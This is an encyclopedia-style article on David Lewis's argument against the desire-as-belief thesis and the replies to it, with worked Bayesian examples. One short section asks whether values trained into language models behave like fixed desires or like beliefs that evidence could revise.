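# Desire as belief: Lewis's argument, the replies, and whether language models hold values as revisable beliefs about what is good

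## What does it mean to say that a desire is a belief about what is good?

The desire-as-belief thesis, a claim in decision theory and the philosophy of mind, holds that a rational agent wants a thing exactly as much as the agent believes it to be good. The American philosopher David Lewis formulated the thesis in 1988 to refute it, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether the refutation works. The dispute bears on an old question in ethics, whether a judgement about what is good can by itself move a person to act. It also bears on whether evidence could correct the values that developers train into a language model.

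Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999) opens with a university department choosing between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible, fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite in every respect, but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would, all things considered, be good. An opponent of Hume's view of motivation takes this as a case in which a belief about what is good overrides a desire, here your desire to hire Neiss.

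Lewis, who defends Hume, answers that some desires are warm and others cold. The wish to have Neiss down the corridor is warm, because the prospect gives you pleasure. The wish to hire the best available candidate is cold, but it is still a desire, and it is what moved you.

### Humeans and anti-Humeans

The idea of a cold desire goes back at least to Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called it confused to talk, as people often do, of a combat between passion and reason. He argued that some passions are calm and produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and, most usefully for Lewis, a "general appetite to good".

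The Humean can easily explain the vote by appeal to that appetite. You want whatever is good and believe that hiring Meane would be good, and together these states move you to vote for Meane, just as thirst and the belief that a glass holds water move you to pick up the glass. On this view, someone without the general appetite could agree with you completely about the candidates and still have no desire to hire Meane. The anti-Humean thinks that no such person could exist, or at least that no such person could be rational. Since both sides can explain the vote, the hiring case alone cannot settle which of them is right.

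Humeans hold that desires move people to act, while beliefs only direct them to the means. In *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, Baker describes a second Humean claim, that desires and beliefs are distinct existences that can vary independently, so a person can want something while thinking it good, thinking it bad, or having no opinion about its value. Anti-Humeans deny this independence for at least evaluative beliefs, which are beliefs that something is good, right or supported by reasons.

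Philosophers often explain the difference between belief and desire as a difference in "direction of fit". The picture comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, and Sobel and Copp (2001) retell her example in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases do not match his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they do not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record and ought to fit the world, while desires are like the list, because a person with a desire tries to make the world fit it.

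Michael Smith, a modern Humean, turned this picture into a definition. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and to dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp think that no version of this definition works. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road does not tend to stop believing that the road is dry, because the driver knows the appearance is misleading. Smith could require that the driver accept the appearance as true, but to accept it is already to believe it, so the definition of belief would be circular. Sobel and Copp also give a counterexample about desire. Sue roots for a football team only while it is winning. Her desire that the team win disappears when she sees it losing, which is how the definition says a belief behaves,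 not a desire.

The shopping list still works as an illustration despite these objections, but they make it hard to use direction of fit as a strict test. Direction of fit also fails to refute the anti-Humean for a more basic reason. A farmer who wants rain goes on wanting it under a clear sky. The anti-Humean can agree, because the belief that supposedly makes up or accompanies the desire is that rain would be good, and a clear sky is no evidence against that. The anti-Humean should instead expect the desire to fade if the farmer comes to believe that rain would ruin the harvest.

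### Three ways to read the thesis

"Desire is belief about the good" can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) mention someone who believes that it would be good to help an old lady across the street. Suppose that this person has no wish to help her. The readings have different implications for this case.

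On the identity reading, the desire is the belief, so the description contradicts itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists this as one of several theories of desire and tentatively traces it to Socrates. The philosopher Alex Gregory defends a similar theory, on which desires are beliefs about reasons rather than goodness. The most widely held rival is the action-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Animals are a problem for the identity reading. A rat seems to want to get away from a cat, but it is doubtful that a rat has the notion of goodness that the belief requires.

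On the necessity reading, belief and desire may be two states, but nobody can have one without the other. Lewis's anti-Humean holds that it is "just impossible" to believe that something would be good and lack the corresponding desire. Lewis himself did not care much about the difference between necessity and identity. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) quotes a passage in which he treats talk of desires necessarily connected to beliefs as equivalent to talk of states that are both beliefs and desires. The two seem metaphysically different, since two things can always go together without being one thing. But the difference does not matter for Lewis's purposes, because either way the desire has to be as strong as the belief.

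The rational-requirement reading is much weaker. On this reading, the person who has no wish to help the old lady can exist but is irrational, in roughly the way that someone with contradictory beliefs is. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that only this reading makes the thesis interesting enough for a formal argument. If the thesis were about the psychology of ordinary people, everyday experience of confused and wayward desires would be enough to refute it, without any need for decision theory.

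That objection may be too quick, because a defender of the identity reading can say that wayward people do want what they think good and merely want something else more. But the formal debate depends little on whether this reply works. A connection that holds in every agent also holds in rational agents, so if Lewis can show that rational agents cannot match their desires to their beliefs about the good, he refutes all three readings. People who are unmoved by what they think good count against the identity and necessity readings but not against the rational requirement.

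The thesis also divides Humeans from anti-Humeans much less sharply if it is read as a requirement of rationality. Bradley and Stefánsson cite Smith, who wrote that Humeans need not deny that the coexistence of certain beliefs and desires is "rationally required". Such a Humean holds that belief and desire are distinct states of mind, but that a rational person will bring them into line. Hájek and Pettit instead read Hume as denying that even a perfectly rational agent's beliefs require any particular desires. By that standard the matching requirement is clearly anti-Humean, though the label doesn't affect the mathematics.

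Lewis also thought that the thesis, if true, would support objectivism in ethics, the view that there are objective truths about what is good. He reasoned that if there are propositions about value, some of them are presumably true. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that they might all be false or indeterminate, though they admit the odd result that if they were all false, a rational agent who knew the whole truth about value would want nothing. Their more important reply is that "good" need not mean "objectively good". A subjectivist, who thinks that value depends on a person's attitudes, can read "A is good" as "A would satisfy my considered desires". Many subjectivists would accept that a rational person wants things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her. She can be uncertain about that, since people sometimes look forward to a holiday and then hate it. Lewis's argument needs some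 uncertainty about value, so a subjectivist could escape it by denying that rational people are ever uncertain on this point, but that denial seems implausible.

Graham Oddie, who defends realism about value, has explained why giving up the thesis would be a problem for realists. He imagines an ideal agent who wants whatever she judges good. If value judgements are beliefs, the desire-as-belief thesis describes this harmony between her desires and her judgements. If Lewis is right, she has to give up either harmony or rationality. Oddie thought that this result, if sound, would come about as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity, though he denied that it was sound. Hájek and Pettit consider this an exaggeration. Bradley and Stefánsson add that subjectivists face the same dilemma, since their ideal agent could not match her desires to her beliefs about what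 would satisfy them.

### Credence and desirability

For his argument, Lewis took a way of measuring belief and desire from the version of Bayesian decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. Lewis's *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted in 1999) gives the guiding idea that our actions serve our values according to our credences, or degrees of belief. Values and credences both attach to propositions, and a proposition is a set of possible ways for the world to be.

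A credence, P(A), is a degree of belief in A. It is a number from 0 to 1, and credences obey the rules of probability. When an agent learns some evidence E, the standard Bayesian rule is conditionalization, on which the new credence in any proposition X equals the old credence in X given E:

P_new(X) = P(X | E) = P(X & E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

The desirability of A, V(A), measures how much the agent wants A to be true, or, on a common interpretation, how welcome the news of A would be. Take a list of possibilities S1, S2 and so on, exactly one of which is the case. Jeffrey's formula is then

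V(A) = Σ P(Si | A) · V(A & Si).

The desirability of A is the average of the desirabilities of the different ways A could be true, each weighted by its probability given A.

We can use the hiring case as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose you care only about whether the new colleague does important work and how pleasant they are to have around. Your credence that Meane will do important work if hired is 0.6, and you value hiring Meane at 0.9 with important work and 0.2 without it. Your credence that Neiss will do important work if hired is only 0.3, but Neiss is better company, so you value hiring Neiss at 1.0 with important work and 0.4 without it.

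V(hire Meane) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

V(hire Neiss) = 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

You vote narrowly for Meane, and then a journal publishes a hostile review of Meane's book. Conditional on the department hiring Meane, your credence had been 0.2 in a hostile review followed by important work, and 0.2 in a hostile review with no important work. Conditionalizing on the review lowers your credence in important work from 0.6 to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The desirability of hiring Meane drops to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and if the review has no bearing on Neiss, Neiss is now ahead. Any Humean can accept that evidence changes what you want in this way, because you value each of the detailed outcomes exactly as before.

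So far goodness has not come into it. The desire-as-belief thesis brings it in by pairing each proposition A with a second proposition, Å (Lewis calls it "A-halo"), which is that A is good. The thesis is then a short equation:

V(A) = P(Å).

Credences stay between 0 and 1, so desirabilities have to fit on the same scale. Hájek and Pettit explain that this is harmless so long as desirabilities have an upper and a lower limit, because their scale is partly arbitrary, like a scale of temperature. In the example, your credence that it would be good to hire Meane has to be 0.62 before the review and 0.55 after it. Whatever you learn, the desirability, which is an average over outcomes, must stay equal to your credence in a single proposition. Lewis claims that this requirement leads to a contradiction except in trivial cases.

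### Why the form of a goal might matter in a language model

A language model is a computer program, built on a neural network, that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first adjust the network's billions of parameters until it predicts a vast body of text well. They then train it further, and may do this by giving it examples of the conduct they want, or by scoring its answers and adjusting the parameters to make answers similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model afterwards steers towards some outcome across many different situations, the developers have implanted a goal, whether or not they meant to. Researchers can also implant one by editing the network's internals. Nobody writes the goal as a line of code, so it takes research to find out what form it has inside the network.

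Suppose developers train a model to protect patients' privacy. The model could acquire a bare tendency to keep medical details secret, the counterpart of a Humean desire. Or it could come to believe that protecting privacy is good, and act on whatever it believes is good. The model might behave the same way in either case for a long time.

Hume's account of desire suggests how desires would differ from beliefs. In his example, a man wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stops wanting it when someone convinces him that he is mistaken. A desire that rests on a factual belief ends when the belief does, but a basic desire rests on no further belief, so evidence cannot remove it in this way. A basic desire also cannot be false, because Hume takes truth to be agreement with the relations of ideas or with matters of fact, and he thinks passions can neither agree nor disagree with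 these. He therefore says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

A goal that changes in response to evidence need not be a belief about what is good. If the model guards medical records only because it expects leaks to harm patients, then proof that a certain disclosure is harmless should change what it does, whether or not its desires are beliefs. The two views differ over values that the model holds for their own sake. On the Humean view, evidence cannot correct such a value, and developers who implanted the wrong one would have to remove it with more training. If the value is a belief, it can be false, and evidence or argument might correct it. But the model would then also be open to bad arguments, including ones that persuade it to give up a value its developers got right.

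## How does Lewis's argument work?

Lewis published one proof against the thesis in 1988 and a shorter one in 1996, after deciding that the first was "needlessly complicated". In the shorter proof, he first shows that a rational agent who satisfies the thesis must regard the truth of a proposition A as irrelevant to whether A is good. He then shows that she cannot keep doing so if she learns from evidence in the standard Bayesian way.

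### From the thesis to Independence

Start with an agent who satisfies the thesis:

V(A) = P(Å).

She then learns that A is true, and nothing more. Write V_A and P_A for her desirabilities and credences afterwards. The thesis applies to rational agents at all times, so her new desire for A has to equal her new credence in Å:

V_A(A) = P_A(Å).

She updates by conditionalization, so her new credence in Å is her old credence in Å given A:

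P_A(Å) = P(Å | A).

Lewis also assumes Invariance, the premise that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is:

V_A(A) = V(A).

Put together, the equations give

P(Å) = V(A) = V_A(A) = P_A(Å) = P(Å | A).

The two ends of this chain make up the condition that Lewis calls Independence: P(Å | A) = P(Å).

Invariance may look like the weak link, since people often lose interest in a thing once they have it. But the weights in Jeffrey's average are already conditional on A. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, writes this out. Give every fully specified possibility w a value u(w) that evidence does not change. Then

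V(A) = Σ u(w) · P(w | A).

Learning A doesn't change any P(w | A), so it doesn't change V(A). In the hiring case, when you hear that the department has hired Meane, your credence in important work becomes 0.6. You had already used that weight to calculate the desirability of hiring Meane, so it stays at 0.62.

Schwarz gives the same derivation in *A note on the scaling of desirability* and points out that it works only if the values of fully specified possibilities stay fixed. An anti-Humean has reason to doubt that they do, because if desires are beliefs about the good, someone who changes her mind about what is good should also change how she values those possibilities.

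Lewis argued in 1988, in a passage that Bradley and List (2009) quote in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, that a fully specified possibility includes everything that matters to its value, including the facts about what is good. Suppose two possibilities contain the same large amount of pain, but pain is bad in the first and the sole good in the second. You value the second as a possibility in which pain is good, whatever you yourself believe about pain. As Lewis wrote, "We just follow the built-in hypothesis". If you found evidence that pain is good, you would move credence from possibilities like the first to possibilities like the second, but you would not revalue either of them.

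This defence gives the anti-Humean much of what she wants, since discoveries about value can still change a person's desires by changing her credences. But several philosophers, including Bradley and List, reject Invariance.

### Why Independence does not last

Independence is hard to believe even before anyone learns anything new. Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, restates it as the claim that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness, and gives a counterexample. John will come to the party only if he is in a good mood, and if he is in a good mood, the party will be a success. So John's coming is evidence that his coming is good.

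Piller also retells a case from the philosopher Huw Price. Price imagines that he is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha and cares only about money, so her death this year would be good if and only if he would inherit a fortune. He would inherit one unless there is a recession. Aunt Agatha would hate to die in a recession and would try to survive until it ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a recession is 0.5, and that her chance of dying this year is 0.1 in a recession and 0.3 otherwise. Price's credence that her death would be good is then 0.5. But given that she dies, the chance that there is no recession is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75, so the desirability of her death is 0.75, which already differs from his credence that it would be good.

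Price's expectations about his aunt seem sensible, so it is hard for a defender of the thesis to insist that no rational agent has credences like these. Lewis's next step also defeats that reply, because it shows that even an agent who starts out with Independence will lose it.

Go back to the hiring case and simplify the numbers. The vote is over, but you have not heard the result. Let A be that the department has hired Meane and Å that hiring Meane would be good, and write ¬ for "not". Your credences are in the middle column:

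| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| A & Å | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| A & ¬Å | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| ¬A & Å | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| ¬A & ¬Å | 0.3 | 0 |

At the start, P(Å) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and P(Å | A) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so A and Å are independent. If the desire-as-belief thesis also holds, V(A) is 0.5.

You then meet a colleague who knows the result and whose judgement you trust completely. She tells you only that either the department has hired Meane or it would have been good to do so, which is the proposition "A or Å". This rules out the last row of the table, so you conditionalize by dividing the other three credences by their total, 0.7. Your credence that hiring Meane would be good rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. But your credence in Å given A is still 0.286 / 0.571 = 0.5, so Independence has failed.

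The desirability of A has not changed either. If the department has hired Meane, what your colleague said is true whether or not Meane was a good choice, so it adds nothing to that supposition. The desirability of A after you learn E is V(A & E), which is just V(A) when E follows from A. You therefore want Meane hired to degree 0.5 and believe to degree 0.71 that hiring Meane would be good.

Other remarks from your colleague could also have made your credence in Å differ from your credence in Å given A. Bradley and List use "not both A and Å", which in the hiring case means that the department has not both hired Meane and been right to do so. This removes the first row of the table. Your credence in Å drops to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and your credence in Å given A drops to 0.

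### Which agents escape?

The proof works only if all four possibilities in the table are open. Under Independence, the credence in each is the product of two credences (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A & Å), so all four are open unless the agent is certain whether A is true or certain whether A is good. The thesis can therefore hold only for an agent who is certain, of every proposition, either whether it is true or whether it is good.

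Few agents are like that. The title of Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995), *Desire-as-belief implies opinionation or indifference*, names the exceptions. An opinionated agent gives all her credence to a single possibility, and so has nothing left to learn. An indifferent agent values all the open possibilities alike, and can match her desires to her beliefs by being certain that everything is good, or that nothing is. Strictly, there is a third exception, an agent who leaves just two possibilities open, one wholly good and the other wholly bad. The thesis fails for her too as soon as she takes a third possibility seriously. John Collins describes the 1995 paper as a considerably simpler proof of Lewis's 1988 result, and in *Supposition and Choice* (Collins 1996) he presents the theorem using Lewis's later proof.

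We can fairly call these cases trivial, because a theory of how rational people's desires relate to their beliefs should apply to people who are unsure of many things and care how those things turn out.

### Looser versions of the thesis

A defender could object that an exact match between desire and belief is too much to demand, and claim only that the two are always close. Hájek and Pettit reply that the gap can be very large, in either direction.

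Suppose your credence in A is 0.01, your credence in Å is 0.1, and Independence holds. When you learn "A or Å", your credence in Å rises to about 0.92, while the desirability of A does not change. A single number can be close to both 0.1 and 0.92 only if "close" means within about 0.41. With more extreme credences, the required tolerance approaches 0.5. A tolerance of 0.5 would make the thesis empty, because a desire fixed at 0.5 would count as close to any credence.

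The same problem arises if desire is always some constant k times the credence in goodness. When the agent learns A, the same k appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so Independence follows as before. In the table, the desirability of hiring Meane is 0.5 before and after your colleague's remark, while your credence in Å rises from 0.5 to 0.71, so k would have to fall from 1 to 0.7. If she had said instead that either the department has hired Meane or hiring Meane would not be good, your credence in Å would have dropped to 0.2 / 0.7, about 0.29, and k would have had to rise to 1.75.

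A more natural complaint is that goodness comes in degrees. Piller's illustration is the difference between being sure that your phone works only half the time and thinking that there is an even chance that it works perfectly. The simple thesis has room for the second state but not for the first. A graded version says that desire equals expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ g · P(A is good to degree g).

Lewis showed in 1988 that nearly the same reasoning also works against this version, and Collins and Williams agree that nothing is lost by discussing the simple thesis instead. If the graded thesis and Invariance hold both before and after one learns A, then the expected goodness of A must be the same whether or not one supposes that A is true. Suppose that hiring Meane could be good to degree 1, 0.5 or 0, that you find these equally likely, and that your credence that the department has hired Meane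 is 0.4, whichever degree is correct. The expected goodness is 0.5. Your colleague then tells you that either the department has hired Meane or hiring Meane would be good to degree 1. The expected goodness rises to about 0.67, but given that the department has hired Meane, it is still 0.5.

Collins also considers a version in which goodness has degrees but belief does not, so that an agent desires A to degree x exactly when she is certain that A is good to degree x. This version fails even if the agent gets no new evidence. Someone who divides her credence equally between A being good to degree 0.9 and to degree 0.1 will desire A to degree 0.5, the average of the two. She would then have to be certain that A is good to degree 0.5, but she is certain that it is not.

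Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's 1996 theorem but also suggest several ways an anti-Humean might escape it.

### The 1988 proof

Lewis's first proof deals with evidence that falls short of certainty. A rumour or a glimpse in bad light may change your credence in E without making you sure of it. For such cases Jeffrey generalised the rule of conditionalization. If your credence in E changes to x, your credence in any proposition X should become

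P_new(X) = x · P(X | E) + (1 − x) · P(X | ¬E).

A change of this kind is a Jeffrey shift. With x = 1 it is ordinary conditionalization.

In Lewis's example, which Piller quotes, Stanley has often escaped the pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan. Frederic discovers that Stanley is not an orphan. He now expects the pirates to be angry, since they will soon find out too. He also thinks Stanley deserves their anger, so he becomes more confident that their anger would be good, and he wants it more. Let A be the proposition that the pirates will be angry with Stanley, and E the proposition that Stanley is not an orphan.

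Suppose that Frederic has only heard a rumour, which brings his credence in E to x. His credence that the pirates' anger would be good is then

P(Å) = x · P(Å | E) + (1 − x) · P(Å | ¬E),

which is a straight line when plotted against x. The desirability of their anger is a more complicated expression:

V(A) = [x · P(A | E) · V(A & E) + (1 − x) · P(A | ¬E) · V(A & ¬E)] / [x · P(A | E) + (1 − x) · P(A | ¬E)].

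The denominator is Frederic's new credence that the pirates will be angry. It appears because the weights have to be conditional on A. The numerator and denominator are both linear in x, but their ratio is usually a curve.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the pirates are angry with probability 0.8 if Stanley is not an orphan and 0.2 if he is, and Frederic values their anger at 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The thesis must still hold if Frederic becomes certain whether Stanley is an orphan, so P(Å | E) is 0.9 and P(Å | ¬E) is 0.1.

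| Credence that Stanley is no orphan (x) | P(Å) | V(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Frederic's desire and belief agree only when he is certain. When he is uncertain, his desire is stronger than his belief. If the pirates are angry, Stanley is probably not an orphan, so their anger is probably deserved. Frederic takes this into account when deciding how much to want them to be angry, but not when judging how likely it is that their anger would be good.

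The curve is a straight line only if E has no bearing on whether A is true, which makes the denominator constant, or E makes no difference to how desirable A is, which makes the whole fraction constant. The thesis would therefore rule out any evidence that changes both how likely a person thinks A is and how much she wants it. But the discovery about Stanley changes both, as does much ordinary news.

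The 1988 proof needs heavier algebra than its successor, but it has the advantage of using an ordinary piece of factual evidence, the rumour about Stanley. The later proof has the agent learn exactly "A or Å" and nothing else, which is odd, and Williams doubts that every proposition could be a rational agent's total evidence. The 1988 proof still relies on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson note that Lewis assumed it there for fully specified possibilities, which is the version that his remark about built-in hypotheses supports.

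### A version without numbers

*Belief, Desire, and Revision* (Collins 1988), which appeared in *Mind* directly after Lewis's paper, gives reason to think that the trouble arises even without a shared numerical scale for beliefs and desires. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, Collins showed that a qualitative form of the thesis conflicts with plausible constraints on how people revise their beliefs. In a qualitative theory, a person simply believes a proposition, disbelieves it or has no opinion.

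A simple case, which is not Collins's own, shows how such a conflict can arise. Let the thesis be that a rational person wants A if and only if she believes that A is good. Assume also that when she learns something compatible with her beliefs, she keeps them all, adds the new information and accepts whatever follows. Suppose you are such a person, and at first you have no opinion about whether the department has hired Meane or whether that would be good. You then learn from a colleague that if the department has hired Meane, hiring Meane was good. You still don't believe that hiring Meane would be good, because for all you know the department has turned Meane down and was right to do so. So, by the thesis, you don't yet want Meane hired. Next you learn that the department has hired Meane. You conclude that this was good, so by the thesis you now want it. Learning A has made you want A, which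 violates a qualitative version of Invariance.

### What the argument would show if it were sound

The proofs work on any reading of "good", so Piller concludes that the argument, if correct, would refute far too much. The same algebra applies to an egoist who thinks that rational people want whatever they believe to be good for themselves. It even applies to a follower of Lewis's own decision theory who believes that the best option is the one with the highest expected utility, and who wants things to the degree that she believes them to be best in that sense. Piller takes this as a sign that something in the argument is wrong.

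Collins is suspicious for a related reason. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he distinguishes doubting particular principles that reason might prescribe from denying, before examining any of them, that reason alone could ever move anyone to act. Lewis's theorem would establish the general denial using only the logic of belief and desire, and Collins doubts that this logic is enough to prove it.

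These are good reasons to examine the premises closely, but they do not identify a mistake. The algebra is correct, so anyone who wants to keep the thesis has to reject another of Lewis's assumptions. Lewis thought the choice was easy. Campbell (2017) reports in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis held that if either the thesis or Bayesian updating must be rejected, it should be the thesis.

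The proofs allow desire and belief to match at times. In the hiring case, they matched perfectly until your colleague spoke. Williams makes this point about Oddie's ideal agent, who may achieve harmony at a particular moment but could lose it on learning a small piece of information.

Suppose the agent is determined to keep her desire that the department hire Meane equal to her credence in Å, the proposition that hiring Meane would be good. When a colleague tells her that either the department has hired Meane or it would have been good to, conditionalization requires her to raise her credence in Å to 0.71. Her desire, calculated by Jeffrey's method from unchanged values, stays at 0.5. She could raise the desire to 0.71 too, but only by revaluing complete possibilities, which Lewis's defence of Invariance rules out. Otherwise she has to leave her credence at 0.5, as though she had not heard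 her colleague. Hájek and Pettit call such an agent "epistemically paralysed" because she can keep her desires equal to her beliefs about the good only by refusing to learn from evidence as a Bayesian should.

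## Does one of Lewis's premises fail?

Besides the desire-as-belief thesis itself, Lewis's proof assumes Invariance, an evidential theory of desirability, conditionalization, and an ordinary proposition Å that stays the same while the agent learns. Critics who want to keep V(A) = P(Å) have attacked each of these assumptions. Several find a gap in the proof, but the thesis often still faces problems.

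### Does a desire survive the news that it has come true?

Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance contradicts the decision theory from which Lewis starts. Let T be a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't". Since any proposition A is either true or false, Jeffrey's formula gives

V(T) = P(A) · V(A) + P(¬A) · V(¬A).

Jeffrey took V(T) to be constant. A tautology is never news, so it marks the neutral point between good news and bad. Now let the agent become more and more confident of A. The weight on ¬A shrinks towards zero, so V(A) has to move towards V(T), and when she is certain of A the two are equal:

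V_A(A) = V(T).

Learning that A is true therefore changes the desirability of A, unless A was neutral to begin with.

This fits the view of desirability as news value. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly exciting, though hearing the opposite would be devastating. It also fits how economists measure a desire, by what someone would give up to satisfy it, because nobody would give up anything for what they know they already have. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same thought in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates holds that people desire only what they lack.

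Yet Invariance seemed to follow from Jeffrey's formula when Williams wrote it out with fixed values for fully specified possibilities. The two results differ in which values they hold fixed. In the hiring case, the desirability of hiring Meane was 0.62 and that of hiring Neiss was 0.58. If your credence that the department has hired Meane is 0.4, then V(T) is 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.58 = 0.596. You then learn that it has hired Meane. If you hold the values of the fully specified possibilities fixed, as Lewis did, the desirability of hiring Meane stays at 0.62 and V(T) rises to 0.62. If you instead hold V(T) fixed, the desirability of hiring Meane drops to 0.596.

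Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, adopt the first scale. They read V(A) as how good you expect reality to be given A, and V(T) as how good you expect it to be on your present information. Invariance then holds, and Lewis's result follows again. Unless the agent has already ruled out A or ruled out Å, they derive what they call the Pessimistic Conclusion, that whatever is not good must be the case. According to Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Jeffrey himself made the Invariance assumption in some form, as did the decision theorist James Joyce, so Lewis was not alone in reading the theory this way.

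If Bradley and Stefánsson are right about the scale, though, the simple thesis fails for another reason. Let V(T) be 0.5 whatever you learn, and suppose you learn that the department has hired Meane and that hiring Meane was good. Your credence in Å is now 1, but the desirability of A is 0.5 because you are certain of A. It doesn't help to follow Socrates and apply the thesis only to things that are still in doubt. If your credence in A is 0.99, the desirability of A can be at most 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.505, while your credence in Å may still be 1.

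Bradley and Stefánsson claim that Lewis's proof fails to refute the simple thesis. They still reject the thesis, because under it, rescuing two drowning friends cannot be twice as desirable as rescuing one.

### Possibilities that judge themselves

Lewis argued that an anti-Humean cannot give up Invariance, because a fully specified possibility already contains the facts about what is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this requires far more propositions about goodness than the thesis does. A possibility in which it rains and rain is good is fully specified in Lewis's sense only if it also settles whether it is good that rain is good, whether that in turn is good, and so on. A possibility that settled every such question would have to include a proposition about its own goodness, something like "it rains, rain is good, and so on, and it would be good for all of this to be the case, including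 this clause".

Self-reference of this kind has often caused trouble in philosophy, and the anti-Humean doesn't need it. You can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without having any view about whether it would be good for rain to be good. The thesis requires a proposition Å for each ordinary proposition A, but not a further proposition about the goodness of Å.

This is a fair complaint about how Lewis built his propositions, but he may be able to do without the self-reference. Suppose each possibility consists of some facts and a theory of value that ranks those facts. You could then give the whole possibility the value that its theory assigns to its facts. Lewis's world in which pain is the sole good would keep its high value whatever you learned, and its theory would not have to rank itself. Bradley and List, whose framework Bradley and Stefánsson recommend, agree that a full account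 of the evaluative facts plausibly determines how we should evaluate the other facts. Lewis seems to need only this for Invariance, provided he lets V(T) vary.

Giving up Invariance also seems to make goodness depend on probability. If your desire for A moves towards neutral as A becomes more likely, under the desire-as-belief thesis your belief that A is good must change too. An objectivist about ethics will find this hard to accept, since a cure for malaria is surely just as good when it is likely.

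Bradley and Stefánsson answer that new evidence can shift numerical degrees of desirability without reordering any worlds. On their view, the objective facts are about which worlds are better than which, and the numbers represent that ranking the way a temperature scale represents which things are warmer. They concede that this won't satisfy an objectivist who thinks the numbers are basic, but they think such a person has to explain where the numbers come from and how anyone could measure them.

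The answer works better for desire than for belief. It makes sense to say that the drop in V(A) comes only from measuring desirability from a neutral point. But P(Å) is your credence in a particular proposition. If that proposition stays the same, you need evidence to change your credence in it, and a convention about how to measure desire gives you no evidence that malaria cures are bad.

### Keeping facts and values apart

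Bradley and List defend a version of the thesis on which Invariance and Independence can both hold. Lewis made Independence fail by having the agent learn "A or Å", which mixes fact with value. Bradley and List consider the case where the agent learns only facts.

They split every possibility into a factual state, which covers everything non-evaluative, and an evaluative state, which covers everything about what is good. They assume that the credence in each combination is the credence in its factual state multiplied by the credence in its evaluative state. In the example below, the numbers are invented and, for simplicity, each row counts as a complete description of the facts.

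| | Achievement matters most (0.7) | Good company matters most (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Meane hired (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Neiss hired (0.6) | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Let A be the top row, and suppose that hiring Meane is good if and only if achievement matters most. Then Å is the left-hand column, and P(Å) is 0.7. The probability of Å given A is 0.28 / 0.4, which is also 0.7. If V(A) is 0.7 as well, the thesis holds.

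Factual evidence can remove a row or change how much weight each row has, but within every row the left-hand cell keeps 70% of that row's credence. So however many facts you learn, P(Å) and V(A) both stay at 0.7. But your colleague's remark, "A or Å", removes only the bottom right cell, so your credence in Å rises to 0.70 / 0.82, about 0.85, while your credence in Å given A is still 0.7.

Many philosophers hold that two worlds with the same facts cannot differ in value, which might seem to rule out combining factual and evaluative states freely. Bradley and List reply that we don't know which theory of value is correct, so even someone who knew all the facts could reasonably leave several evaluative states open. A theory of rational belief is concerned with what is possible for all the agent knows, and the combinations in the table are possible in that sense.

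A more serious limitation is that the construction protects complete factual descriptions much better than the things people ordinarily want. Suppose your credence that Meane will do important work is 0.6. If achievement matters most, hiring Meane is good only if important work follows, and if good company matters most, it isn't good at all. The desirability of hiring Meane is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. After the hostile review, your credence in important work falls to 0.5 and the desirability falls to 0.35. If "hiring Meane would be good" were a purely evaluative proposition, your credence in it could not fall, because the review is a fact. So the proposition must partly concern the facts, and then nothing guarantees that it will be independent of A.

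Bradley and List recognise this, and say that the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to complete factual descriptions. For other propositions, they say, desire and belief may not match. But the options people vote on are not complete descriptions of the world. Williams makes a similar complaint about theories that link desire only to beliefs about complete outcomes. He writes that it is natural to want an account of what moves someone who believes that giving this money to charity is good.

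The construction gives no protection when A and Å are correlated, but Bradley and List argue that Invariance is no longer plausible in those cases. If A is evidence about whether A is good, it is no surprise that learning A should change how you evaluate it. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound", because his conclusion follows only when facts and values are correlated, and his premise is then unjustified.

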